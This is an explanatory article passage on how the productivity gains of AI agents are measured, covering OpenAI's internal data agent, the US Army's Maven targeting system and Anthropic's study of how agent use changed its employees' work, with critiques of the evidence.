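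Past queries caused a similar problem. The team had tried giving the agent all of them as examples, but most were quick explorations that nobody had meant to reuse. The team now ranks queries by how trustworthy they are, from those behind popular dashboards, usually written by data scientists, down to one-off queries. Tang told VentureBeat that in the team's tests, the agent did better with a small amount of accurate, carefully chosen context than with everything available.

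Box's survey measures how widely companies have connected their agents. By that measure, OpenAI's first version, with 40 tools, would have looked more advanced than the later one with 13. But a company with many connections could still get worse answers than one that had made fewer and removed the duplicates.

Access to the right table didn't guarantee that the agent used it either. Tang said the model was overconfident and would choose a table and start its analysis too soon. The team improved the results by instructing it to spend longer comparing possible tables first, though this made its answers slower.

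Two OpenAI engineers built the agent in three months, with AI writing 70% of the code. Those three months don't include most of the integration work. OpenAI already kept the code for every table in one repository, and its data engineers enforced common conventions and removed duplicate or unclear columns. Table owners had recorded each table's importance and how fresh its data should be. A company with conflicting records in a dozen old systems could copy the agent in three months and still spend years integrating its data. OpenAI also sells the models and programming tools it used, so it has a reason to make building such an agent look easy.

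### The US Army's Maven system

Military accounts often measure savings by the number of staff needed. A 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images with data from many other sources. According to the study, about 20 people using the system could match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began in 2003.

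A hundredfold reduction is too large to dismiss as noise, but much else changed in those two decades. Sensors, communications and weapons improved, and the corps revised its procedures while working with the software's developers. It also developed its methods largely in exercises, where information is more orderly than in war and mistakes have smaller consequences. Some of the 2,000 may have done work that the newer team left to other units.

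Speed and staffing figures also leave out the most important measure, how often the targets were correct. A team can process targets faster by checking each one less carefully. A better test would give the same exercise to two similar teams, one with the connected data and one with the older separate systems, and count both their decisions and their errors. Even that test would measure the whole system rather than the AI alone, and much of the gain could come from putting the data on one screen, which requires no AI.

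### When people can't read all the output

Anthropic's study of its own staff suggests that a company with well-connected agents may run short of human attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead.

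Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Following the same person rules out the possibility that adopters had always been more productive. But other changes at the same time could still explain the rise, such as better models, more customers or a heavier workload that led someone to try the tools. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, especially when agents write most of them.

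Anthropic is an unusual employer because its staff build the model they use. But the limit that Wilmers and colleagues describe follows from the same scarcity of attention that Sims modelled. If an agent takes five minutes to do an analysis that would take an employee two hours, and the employee then spends an hour checking it, the company saves less than an hour. Faster access to data could shorten the five minutes, but checking would still take an hour unless the agent also showed its sources in a form that was quicker to check.
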